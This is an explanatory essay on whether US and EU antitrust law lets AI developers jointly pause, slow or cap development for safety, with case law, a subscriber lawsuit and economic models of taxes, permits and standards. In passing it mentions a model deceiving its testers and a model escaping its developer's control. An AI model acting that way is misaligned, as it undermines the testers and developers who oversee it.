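In the United States, a developer may slow down on its own, and rivals may share a good deal of safety work. An agreement to cap sales is almost certainly illegal, and an agreement to cap the speed of development probably is too. It is harder to say whether developers may agree to pause when a model fails a safety test, because no American court appears to have ruled on such an agreement.

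### Two tests for agreements among competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts read the law as banning only unreasonable restraints.

If competitors agree to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, a court will usually condemn the agreement per se, without examining its effects or the reasons for it. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, under which the plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can then show that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

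Under either test, private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their damages, and each defendant is liable for the whole sum. State attorneys general can sue even if the federal government does not object. The Department of Justice (DOJ) can also prosecute cartels as crimes.

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court struck down the National Collegiate Athletic Association's limit on how many football games its members could sell to television. The Court said it would ordinarily condemn such a limit per se, but it applied the more lenient rule of reason because college football can't exist unless the teams agree on some rules. The limit failed even that test because it raised prices and kept games off the air without making the contests any better. AI developers would struggle to qualify for the rule of reason on this ground, because they already sell AI without restraining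 each other.

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is a bigger obstacle to such an agreement. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Court called this defence a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so judges could ask how an agreement affects competition but not whether competition is good. An industry that considers competition too dangerous therefore has to take that argument to Congress.

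### Does avoided harm to outsiders count?

Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not parties to any transaction. But the engineers' case also involved outsiders, since most people on a bridge when it collapses never hired the engineer, and the Court still refused to consider their safety as a reason for suppressing competition. AI may threaten far more people, but the Court's reasoning did not depend on how many people were at risk.

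Later cases had similar outcomes. In the 1980s, lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court was willing to assume that the old fees were too low and that higher ones had improved the defence of the accused, but in 1990 it still held the boycott illegal per se. In 2021 the NCAA argued that it deserved special treatment because its limits on benefits for student athletes served higher education, and the Court rejected the argument.

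A 1993 case gives AI developers a little room to defend an agreement on restraint. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Ivy League colleges had agreed not to compete for students by offering more financial aid. A federal appeals court told the trial judge to consider whether the agreement helped needy students attend. Because these students were the colleges' own customers, the colleges could describe the benefit as more choice for consumers. AI developers could likewise argue that an agreement makes AI safer for the people who buy it, but they would find it much harder to defend one on the grounds that it protects people who don't.

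American courts therefore don't judge restraint by its effect on total welfare. In the earlier illustration with harm of 0.5 per unit, society gains from a cartel of four developers although users lose. A court would still condemn this cartel for limiting output. If it did look at the effects, it would count the users' loss and probably disregard the outsiders' gain, however large the harm per unit.

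Some antitrust specialists want enforcers to keep rejecting safety as a justification for restraining competition. In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted an expert panel and reported the members' views without saying who held them. One member thought that enforcers have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh safety against competition, and that if they accepted safety as a reason, they would face demands to accept whatever other social goals were fashionable.

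### Five kinds of agreement

The legal risk depends mainly on how much an agreement limits each developer's own decisions.

| Agreement | Likely treatment in the US | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Rule of reason, low risk | Each developer still decides what to build and sell |
| Common safety tests | Rule of reason, low to moderate risk | Tests can reveal rivals' plans or keep competitors out |
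| Pause after a failed test | Uncertain, high risk | One developer's failure can stop another's work |
| Cap on development speed | Probably illegal per se | Customers get fewer improvements |
| Cap on sales | Illegal per se | It is an ordinary output cartel |

Threat information includes newly found weaknesses in models and attackers' methods. Common tests are more legally sensitive than sharing this information. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models, but only on models they had already released. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that they may have avoided unreleased models because they feared regulators. A company that tests a rival's unreleased model learns what the rival's next product can do and perhaps when it will arrive, which could help the two companies coordinate without discussing it.

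Companies can also use a common test to shut out competitors. In 1980, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association to keep plastic pipe out of its safety code, and won by 394 votes to 390. They claimed that plastic was a fire hazard. The Supreme Court later refused them immunity from the antitrust laws. If large AI developers wrote a test that only a company with their budgets could pass, they would risk a similar lawsuit.

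For pauses, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a detailed scheme in 2023. Evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They all resume once they have safeguards that meet agreed thresholds. Felstead compares the legal risk of four versions:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This carries little risk because there is no agreement.
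- The developers sign a contract with each other to pause. A court could condemn this per se.
- Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them to stop when one model fails. Independent auditors and objective tests would make this easier to defend.
- A law requires the pause. Developers who obey it are not conspiring.

Developers may gain little protection from antitrust law by each signing a separate contract with an auditor. In 1939 the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors who had each dealt with the same cinema chain, because each knew that the plan needed the others. Suppose one developer's model fails a safety test on pathogen design, and the auditor tells a second developer to stop work on a similar model that has passed. The second developer's customers then lose a product because of a promise that was worth making only if its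 rivals made it too.

A cap on development speed could limit the computing power used in training, the kind of training runs or the use of AI to build better AI. The law firm Holland & Knight finds these three possibilities in Amodei's proposal. Developers might argue that such a cap restricts research rather than output, but the nearest American precedent is unfavorable to them. In 1969 the DOJ accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to hold back the development and installation of pollution controls. The case settled, so no court decided which test applied, but the government had treated an agreement to slow research as a violation of Section 1. The carmakers' agreement delayed a safety technology, whereas a cap on AI development would delay the dangerous product itself, a difference that matters a great deal for welfare but may matter very little legally.

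How developers describe an agreement also affects its legal risk. Holland & Knight contrast a joint promise to slow down with a plan to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much safer legally, but it leaves each developer as free to race as before. Careful wording would give little legal protection to a developer that privately expected its rivals to slow down, since courts can infer an agreement from what companies do.

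### A pause as part of a larger project

Lawyers could try to avoid per se treatment by arguing that a pause is an ancillary restraint, meaning a limit on competition that is subordinate to a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary for it. In a 1985 case, two retailers had put up a building together and agreed not to sell certain of each other's products there. The agreement had helped make the project possible, because neither retailer would want to share a site with a store that sold the same products. A federal appeals court therefore judged the agreement by the rule of reason.

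AI developers could set up a joint laboratory to test their unreleased models. If the testers found a dangerous new capability, every developer would learn about it, and one of them might use that knowledge to build it too. The developers could therefore agree not to release any model with that capability until the laboratory had found a safeguard. They would describe the pause as necessary to get everyone to hand over their models.

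A plaintiff could respond that testing doesn't require a pause, since OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models without promising one. The developers would then have to show why unreleased models are different. In most proposals, the testing exists for the sake of the pause, so it is hard to call the pause subordinate to the testing. Even if the developers persuaded a court to apply the rule of reason, they would still have to identify some benefit for competition, and *Professional Engineers* would remain an obstacle.

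The argument works best for a short pause that covers only the tested capability and ends as soon as a safeguard exists. It is weakest for a general slowdown, because a court would have trouble finding a larger project that the slowdown serves.

The Institute for Law & AI's paper *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* suggests a different route, through professional standards. Doctors, lawyers and engineers set standards that limit competition to some degree, and some Supreme Court opinions have treated such standards more leniently. The paper derives three conditions from those opinions: a professional body must issue the standard, the standard must not directly affect prices or output, and it must correct a market failure, such as clients' inability to judge the quality of the work. An association of AI engineers might therefore be able to forbid its members to build unsafe AI.

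The paper claims only that there is a reasonable argument for applying the rule of reason, not that the standard would survive it. Each condition would be hard to meet. AI engineers have no body comparable to the American Medical Association, so they would first have to create one, and a court might suspect that their employers were behind it. A ban on building certain models also looks very much like a limit on output. As for market failure, buyers of AI often can't tell how safe it is, so a standard could help them choose. But the main reason for restraint here is harm to outsiders, and correcting that doesn't necessarily improve competition.

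### Partial protections

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures in research, testing and production under the rule of reason. Members that notify the government of their venture are liable only for actual damages instead of triple damages. The act would probably cover developers that signed a contract to design safety tests together or exchange research results.

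The act wouldn't cover most agreements to restrain output. Felstead notes that Congress excluded agreements that restrict the marketing or provision of members' products, and exchanges of information about prices and sales that the venture doesn't reasonably need. Congress also excluded most restrictions on members' other research, which would include a cap on development speed. So the act protects joint work on a safeguard, but probably not an agreement to hold back until the safeguard is ready.

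The usual model for sharing threat information is a statement the DOJ and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in April 2014. They said companies could share technical information about cyberattacks, such as signs of an intrusion or ways to block it, with little antitrust risk. Congress then exempted such sharing from antitrust law in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Developers could plausibly rely on these precedents to warn each other that criminals were using AI agents to exploit a software flaw. Evidence that a model had deceived its testers fits less well, since the deception might not involve a cyberattack.

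Developers used to have broader guidance. In 2000 the DOJ and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, promising to apply the rule of reason to restraints that were reasonably necessary to a productive joint project. The guidelines also had two "safety zones", one for collaborators with a combined market share of 20% or less, and one for joint research if at least three independent research efforts could substitute for it. An agreement among all the leading AI developers would probably have fallen outside both.

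The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 because they considered them out of date. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, dissented. In 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into possible replacements, and several submissions asked for protection for AI safety work. The AI guidance that the DOJ published on 3 December covers a different subject. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) describes it as advice to prosecutors on judging companies' internal compliance programmes.

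A company can also submit a plan to the DOJ for a business review. The DOJ may say that it has no present intention to challenge the plan, say that it might, or decline to state a position. A favourable letter is valuable because it covers a specific agreement. But it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the states, and the DOJ can change its position. Developers would also have to disclose the plan before acting on it, and they may not have time for that if a model has just failed a test.

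### What officials say is already legal

In September 2026, Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. An analysis on Mondaq collected replies from several current and former enforcers, who said that safety work is already legal. Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general in charge of the DOJ's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law left enough room for such work and offered to meet with any leading laboratory that had a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division before 2025, said that the antitrust laws don't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said that existing laws already deal with dangerous and defective products.

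These remarks support the first two rows of the table better than the rest. Kanter also said that AI companies don't need to coordinate to make their products safe, which offers little support for a joint slowdown. Khan said that the law already applies to unsafe AI, which is largely a separate question from what rivals may agree on. Woodward mentioned the 2014 cybersecurity statement as a model, but it covers technical information, not release dates. The analysis on Mondaq similarly distinguishes sharing information about a model's weakness from agreeing on the pace of innovation.

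A new head of the Antitrust Division could also see the matter differently from Woodward. In July 2026 the president nominated Adam Candeub for the post, Legal 500 reported.

Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, also thinks developers have more room for joint safety work than the argument about a waiver suggests, according to the summary of his views in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety assurances, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Altman is probably right about letting in outside evaluators, since each company can do that alone. Most of the Chamber's panellists opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance, which suggests that even people who trust the existing law find it hard to say where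 the limits are.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country in the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*. The complaint makes a single claim under Section 1 and seeks triple damages and a court order to end the alleged agreement (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

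The plaintiffs say the companies made the agreement largely in public. According to the complaint, Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right" within about an hour of Amodei's essay on 12 September. Altman agreed that the leading companies needed to pace themselves and committed OpenAI to the first step of the plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward. The plaintiffs also allege private contacts between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including a working group that had met regularly since July.

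The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, as Huamani reports. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961, even when competitors hope to profit from the result. But the plaintiffs argue, as *Professional Engineers* did, that the companies may not decide "among themselves that competition is too dangerous", a phrase from the complaint that appears in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

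The companies' best defence may be that they never agreed to slow down. Section 1 requires an agreement, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that parallel behaviour alone is not enough. Rivals can praise an essay without agreeing to act on it. The first step of Amodei's plan, letting independent evaluators work inside the companies, doesn't limit output. The alleged working group could therefore matter more than the public statements, depending on what its members discussed. The case against SpaceXAI looks weaker, because the private contacts that Levine describes involve only the other three companies.

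The claim for damages is unusual as well. Subscribers normally complain that a cartel raised the price, but these subscribers say they will pay the same price for a product that improves too slowly. To use invented numbers, suppose 20 million people pay $20 a month for a subscription that is worth 10% less than it would have been under competition. Each loses $2 a month, which comes to $480 million a year in total, or $1.44 billion after tripling. The real loss would be very hard to measure, because nobody can observe the models that the companies would have released without the agreement. In their complaint, the plaintiffs concede that the alleged slowdown had not yet affected any product when they sued.

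SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In mid-November a federal judge refused to let the company separate itself (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling was procedural and did not settle whether the companies had an agreement or which test applies. The court had scheduled the first case conference for 23 December.

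### Does the White House accord change anything?

Eleven days after the lawsuit began, six companies signed the White House accord on safety controls and audits. Tam's *United States* lists the accord among the voluntary safeguards that the administration prefers to binding rules. Because it is voluntary, the companies can't claim that the law compelled them to sign.

The president's support does not protect the developers either. In the 1930s, oil companies jointly bought surplus gasoline to keep the price from falling, and said that federal officials had known and approved. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval gave the companies no immunity, which only Congress could have granted. The president's role makes a federal case over the accord unlikely for now, but states and subscribers could still sue.

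As it stands, the accord should carry little antitrust risk, since a promise to have one's own controls checked doesn't restrict output. The risk would increase if the companies used the audits to coordinate, for example if an auditor passed one company's competitively sensitive release plans to another. If the companies also agreed to stop work whenever an auditor found a danger in any of their models, the accord would become Alaga and Schuett's scheme with an auditor as intermediary. Smaller developers might also object if customers came to insist on audits that only the largest companies could afford.

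### European law

EU competition law is at least as strict as American law about joint limits on development. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly covers agreements that limit production, technical development or investment. The European Commission fined the German carmakers under this article and did not have to measure the effects of their agreement, much as an American court does not have to measure effects under the per se rule.

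But under Article 101(3) companies can try to justify any agreement, even one of that kind. They must prove four things: that the agreement improves production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restrictions are indispensable, and that substantial competition remains. "Consumers" means the customers in the market that the agreement affects, so it is again hard to justify an agreement by its benefits to outsiders.

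The sustainability chapter of the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on horizontal agreements lets companies count "collective benefits", which go to society at large, when justifying a restriction of competition. The customers who pay for the restriction must substantially overlap with the people who benefit, and those customers' share of the benefit must fully compensate them for what they lose. For example, drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air, so their share of that benefit counts. If Europeans pay more for clothes made from cotton grown with less water, the benefit to people living where the cotton is grown doesn't count.

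Antitrust authorities can approve an agreement among competitors to stop selling certain products. In 1999 the European Commission approved one in which nearly all the makers of washing machines in Europe agreed to stop producing and importing the least efficient models. The Commission estimated that the environmental benefits were more than seven times the extra cost of the more efficient machines, and that buyers would also recover that cost through lower electricity bills.

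An AI sales cartel would find this test hard to pass. In the four-developer illustration, users lose 0.195 and harm to outsiders falls by 0.3*d*, where *d* is the harm per unit. If *s* is the share of the avoided harm that would have fallen on users themselves, they come out even only when

*d* = 0.65/*s*.

Even if users suffered all of the harm, *d* would have to reach 0.65, compared with the 0.35 at which the cartel starts to benefit society as a whole. If they suffered half of it, *d* would have to be 1.3, which is more than any buyer would pay above cost. At that level of harm, society would be better off with no output at all. (As before, the numbers only illustrate the model.)

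The overlap rule would favour some safety agreements over others. Nearly everyone who uses AI would be at risk in an epidemic, so a pause that prevented one would protect the customers who had to wait for the product. A pause that mainly protected people outside Europe from fraud would help those customers much less. Benefits that build up slowly, as they do when harm accumulates over time, also count for less because the Commission discounts future gains.

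The Commission might not treat AI safety as a matter of sustainability, though its definition of the term is broad and includes human rights. Article 101(3) would apply either way, and the developers would have to judge for themselves whether their agreement qualified and prove it if someone challenged them. The agreement would also have to be lawful in the United States, where a pause that satisfied the Commission because it protected European users could still be illegal per se.

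## Should the law permit joint restraint, or would other measures do better?

Developers who want to jointly cap their sales or slow their research would probably need Congress to change the law. Congress could exempt them from antitrust law, but it could also tax AI use, cap it or set safety standards. An exemption makes sense only if it would do better than these measures, or if Congress will not adopt them.

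### Who has asked for an exemption

In 2024 the economist James Miller, who wrote a free-market textbook, proposed letting AI companies collude. He argued that people living near a noisy bakery can bargain with the baker or move away. If the bakery pollutes a whole city, too many people are affected to bargain, but the city government can step in. No single government can stop a global harm, and politicians have little reason to try if the harm lies far in the future. They are even less likely to act when people disagree about whether the harm is real. Miller thought the risk that AI kills everyone was global, long-term and disputed, so the usual remedies would fail.

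Businesses have long wanted to restrict competition, as Adam Smith complained in the eighteenth century, and Miller suggested making use of this. He expected collusion to raise profits and reduce innovation, and worried that it might make the companies dangerously powerful, but thought it could still be the lesser evil. His argument is strongest for the risk of extinction, which matters far more than higher prices, and weaker for fraud, which governments already have good reasons to fight.

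In September 2026 Amodei made a smaller request, asking Washington to grant "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Such a waiver would let rivals discuss dangers with less fear that a court would treat the meeting as evidence of a conspiracy, but it would not obviously let them act on what they discussed.

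Developers would have to do more than talk to carry out the rest of Amodei's plan, because it includes limits on the rate of progress. Holland & Knight describe one possible limit, which would apply to a model that can exploit software flaws by itself at a certain success rate. Its developer could not develop or deploy it further until it passed specified alignment tests. Such limits would apply to research and release, and developers would still set their own prices. In a footnote, Amodei mentions "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions" as ways to make coordination legal.

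The other chief executives supported pacing more clearly than they supported a waiver. Neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan in his reply, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and didn't need a waiver to do so. The three companies were also working on an industry standards body, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

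Proposals in Washington differed widely in scope. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, wanted to let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to take their data. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports on the effort, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relays a report that the proposal had gone into the annual defence bill. Such a law would protect warnings between rivals but not a joint slowdown. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover one, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

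### Would an exemption protect the leaders from competition?

Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the FTC, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Speaking for himself, he accused companies that ask for both of wanting barriers to entry to protect their position. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies".

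Anthropic's position adds to the suspicion, because a leading company gains from any rule that keeps its rivals behind it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was ahead when its chief executive proposed slowing the race, and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

An exemption without regulation would do little to keep newcomers out, though. If the leaders slow down, outsiders have more time to catch up, and if the leaders sell less, outsiders gain customers. Regulation can keep newcomers out because some of its costs are the same for a small company as for a large one. In the textbook model, each of four competing developers earns 0.04 per period, and a fifth would bring everyone's profit down to 0.028. If audits cost every developer 0.03 per period, the four can stay in business but a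 fifth would lose money by entering. (This and the other worked numbers below are illustrations, not estimates for AI.)

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that heavy regulation will strangle new companies in this way. Lawmakers can reduce the danger by exempting small developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the House introduced in July 2026, covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A startup would face the costs only once it trained models that large, though that might be when it began to threaten the leading developers.

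Developers could also use a safety agreement as cover for higher prices. A member of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel recalled that industries have long written anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. One reply is that a limit on research need not reduce sales, and regulators can check prices and sales. A stronger reply would be to tax away the extra profit. Four developers together earn 0.25 per period as a cartel and 0.16 when they compete, so a fixed levy of 0.09 on the group would remove the financial motive without changing the cartel's output. Developers who wanted only the safety benefit should be willing to accept it.

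Some lawmakers doubt that Congress should grant a waiver. They share the worry that it would strengthen the largest companies, according to PYMNTS. One member of the Chamber's panel preferred guidance from the antitrust agencies because they can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can change a law. Another called for regulating AI before release instead. Guidance would help developers share research and run joint tests, but it cannot stop customers from suing over a slowdown.

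### A tax on output

Suppose four developers compete and each unit of output does marginal harm *m* = 1/3, as in the first illustration of accumulating harm. The best output for society is then 1 − *m* = 0.667. The four competitors sell 0.8 in total, while a cartel would sell 0.5.

A tax of *t* per unit raises every developer's cost by *t*, so competitors' total output falls to N(1 − *t*)/(N + 1). It reaches the best level when

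*t* = *m* − (1 − *m*)/N.

With these numbers the tax is 0.167, half the marginal harm. The price has to be 0.333 above production cost to discourage every use worth less than the harm it does. Developers with market power already charge a markup, which in this model equals the quantity each one sells. At the best output each sells 0.167, so the markup covers half the gap and the tax covers the rest. With very many developers, the markup would disappear and the tax would have to equal the whole harm.

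A tax equal to the whole harm would be too high here. It would cut output to 0.533, which is as far below the best level as the untaxed output of 0.8 is above it, so society would be no better off than without a tax. If the marginal harm were below 0.2, the formula would give a subsidy instead of a tax.

The best tax raises discounted welfare per period from 0.213 to 0.222, whereas a cartel lowers it to 0.208. The tax's gain is only about 4%, and it would disappear if collecting the tax cost more than 8% of the revenue. The case for a tax is much stronger when AI is more harmful. At a marginal harm of 0.8, the best tax raises welfare from −0.16 to 0.02, while a cartel raises it only to −0.025.

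A fixed tax works less well when damage rises faster than the stock, because the harm from one more unit then grows over time. Benchekroun and Long (1998) showed that a tax that depends only on the current stock can lead competing firms to the best output at every date. Each firm holds back a little because it expects today's output to raise tomorrow's tax, so the tax can be slightly lower than the formula above suggests.

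In the illustration where damage rises with the square of the stock, the tax on four developers starts at 0.007 and settles at 0.30. At both points it is less than the harm from the last unit sold, which is 0.22 at the start and 0.45 in the long run. With this tax, discounted welfare per period, starting from no stock, is 0.303, compared with 0.292 under a cartel and 0.267 under untaxed competition. Two developers would sell too little at first, so under the same rule they start with a subsidy of 0.26 and end with a tax of 0.11.

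To use such a rule, a government would have to measure the stock of capacity to misuse AI, and nobody yet knows how. It might base the tax on the number of reported incidents instead, but developers could then lower their tax by hiding incidents.

### Permits, liability and standards

A tax is one of several ways to change output, and most of the alternatives also change who gets the money. The table uses four developers and a marginal harm of 1/3.

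| Illustration, per period | Output | Users' surplus | Developers' profit | Paid to the public or victims | Harm | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.267 | 0.213 |
| Cartel | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.208 |
| Tax of 0.167, or auctioned permits | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Free permits | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
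| Full liability | 0.533 | 0.142 | 0.071 | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.213 |
| Safety standard that halves the harm at a cost of 0.05 per unit | 0.76 | 0.289 | 0.144 | 0 | 0.127 | 0.307 |

Under a public cap, the government decides how much AI developers may sell in total and issues permits for that amount. If it auctions permits for 0.667 units, bidding raises their price to 0.167, and the result is the same as with the tax. If it gives the permits away, users pay just as much, but the developers keep the money and earn almost as much as a cartel would. The government would have to limit how many permits one company could hold, because a developer that bought all of them would be a monopolist and would use only three-quarters.

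Caps and taxes differ when the government misjudges demand, as Martin Weitzman showed in 1974. Suppose the keenest customer will pay 1.2 above cost instead of the expected 1. Under the tax, output rises to 0.827, close to the new best level of 0.867. The cap holds it at 0.667, and society loses about 0.02 per period. But if a little more output could push the stock past a dangerous threshold, a cap is safer because it keeps output fixed regardless of demand.

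Taxing or capping sales doesn't make each unit sold less harmful. A developer pays the same tax on a model with good safeguards as on one with none. Neither measure stops fraudsters who will keep buying at higher prices, or thieves who copy a model's weights instead of buying access.

Liability gives developers a reason to reduce the harm per unit. If a developer had to pay victims in full and a safeguard costing 0.05 per unit could halve the harm, the developer would adopt it without being told to, because it would save 0.167 per unit in damages. Total welfare would rise to 0.295. Without such a safeguard, full liability would make developers sell too little, for the same reason that a tax equal to the whole harm does. They would sell the best amount if they paid for half the harm, but would then have less reason to invest in safeguards.

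Liability works poorly for harm that builds up from many sources, and governments may weaken it. On 12 November 2026 the White House urged federal agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer argue in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* that the real purpose is to protect AI developers from paying for hacks like the one at Hugging Face.

A safety standard reduces the harm from each unit. In the table, it halves that harm and adds 0.05 to the cost of each unit, and welfare rises to 0.307, far above the level under the best tax. Output hardly falls, and users lose much less than under a cartel. A standard that halves the harm would do better than the tax as long as it added less than 0.167 to the cost of each unit. But if developers don't know how to make AI safer, a standard can only forbid them to sell it, and the only way left to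 reduce the harm is to cut output.

Lawmakers also have to decide which harms a standard should cover. Anthropic drafted a bill that would let the government block a model if it posed an imminent risk of causing $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A model used in a million small frauds would not meet that test, even if the frauds together cost more than $1 billion. Such a law could prevent some disasters, but other measures would be needed for much of the harm that builds up from smaller incidents.

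### Standards, taxes and waiting periods for new models

The preliminary preprint *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, compares measures that affect when developers release AI systems. In its model, two firms develop AI at the same pace, and longer development makes a system better and safer. In the main example, the first firm to release gets 70% of the market.

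In this example, a firm with no rival would release at time 2.40 (in arbitrary units), while the best date for society is 2.64. Qi finds that two rival firms would both release at 0.38, when their systems are still poor and dangerous.

A minimum standard can get both firms to release at the best date. Neither can gain by rushing when the law forbids it to release an unfinished system, and once both systems meet the standard, waiting only costs the firms money. A tax equal to the harm moves the release date only to 0.78, because it makes an unsafe system less profitable but the first firm to release still gets most of the customers. Qi therefore concludes that a tax needs to be combined with a standard.

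| Qi's example | Release date | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 0.38 | −0.587 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 0.109 |
| Credible mutual commitment | 2.40 | 0.702 |
| Minimum standard | 2.64 | 0.705 |

The example probably overstates the harm of leaving the firms unregulated. Under Qi's payoff formula, a firm whose rival releases at 0.38 earns 0.15 by releasing then too and 0.21 by waiting until 2.40. One firm would therefore wait, and welfare without regulation would be about 0.06. The same correction raises welfare under the tax to about 0.41, but the standard still does best.

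Qi also claims that mandatory delays backfire. Suppose a firm has to announce that its system is finished, stop developing it and wait a fixed period before release. Qi argues that the firm would announce earlier to keep the same release date, so customers would get a worse system.

This depends on development stopping when a firm announces its system. Qi accepts that a delay would make systems safer if firms could keep improving them during the wait. In practice, a developer might have to leave a model's weights unchanged so that evaluators test what customers will use. But it could still improve the filters around the model, and software makers could fix the flaws the model had found in their products.

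A mandatory wait may be pointless if nobody does anything useful during it, but Qi's preprint does not establish that it makes AI less safe, even if all development stops. In Qi's formula, the wait reduces the value of being first and of being second by the same percentage, so a firm that would have released at 0.38 without the rule would still announce at 0.38 and release the same system later.

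The small gap between the standard and the commitment is weak evidence for letting developers agree among themselves, because their most profitable joint date happens to be close to the best one in this example. If harm counted for ten times as much, they would still choose a date of 2.40, and welfare would be 0.59 under their agreement and 0.67 under the right standard. The model also has no prices, so it leaves out the harm to users if an agreement made AI more expensive. It treats a better system as a safer one, although a more capable system may be more dangerous.

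A government also has to be able to define what counts as safe enough. The EU has repeatedly fallen behind in writing detailed technical standards for AI, and Qi warns that a standard nobody can define precisely may become just a waiting period.

### What if governments can't do it?

The practical case for collusion is that a government may not know how harmful AI is, may not want to act, or may not be able to reach the companies involved.

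The government's uncertainty about the harm is a poor reason, by itself, to prefer a cartel. Suppose the government knows only that the marginal harm lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Its best guess is 0.5, so it would set a tax of 0.375 per unit. Four competing developers would then sell 0.5 units in total, exactly what a cartel would sell. But the developers would earn a total of 0.0625 instead of 0.25, and the public would collect 0.1875 in tax. Developers may know more than the government about the danger, but a cartel that bears none of the harm has no reason to act on what it knows. The government could require developers to share that information.

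A lack of political will is a more serious problem. President Trump has called the danger from AI a hoax and rejected calls to regulate the industry. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026, but what AI policy they will pursue is still unclear (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Both parties have members who support safety rules for frontier models, but the scope and timing of any law are uncertain under divided government, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

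An exemption would also need an act of Congress, which the president could veto. It might still pass more easily than a tax, because developers would lobby for it and against the tax. But once they had the exemption, they would resist replacing it. In the illustration, replacing a permitted cartel with the best tax would cut their profit by more than half. Congress might also feel less pressure to pass a proper law if it believed the developers had dealt with the problem themselves.

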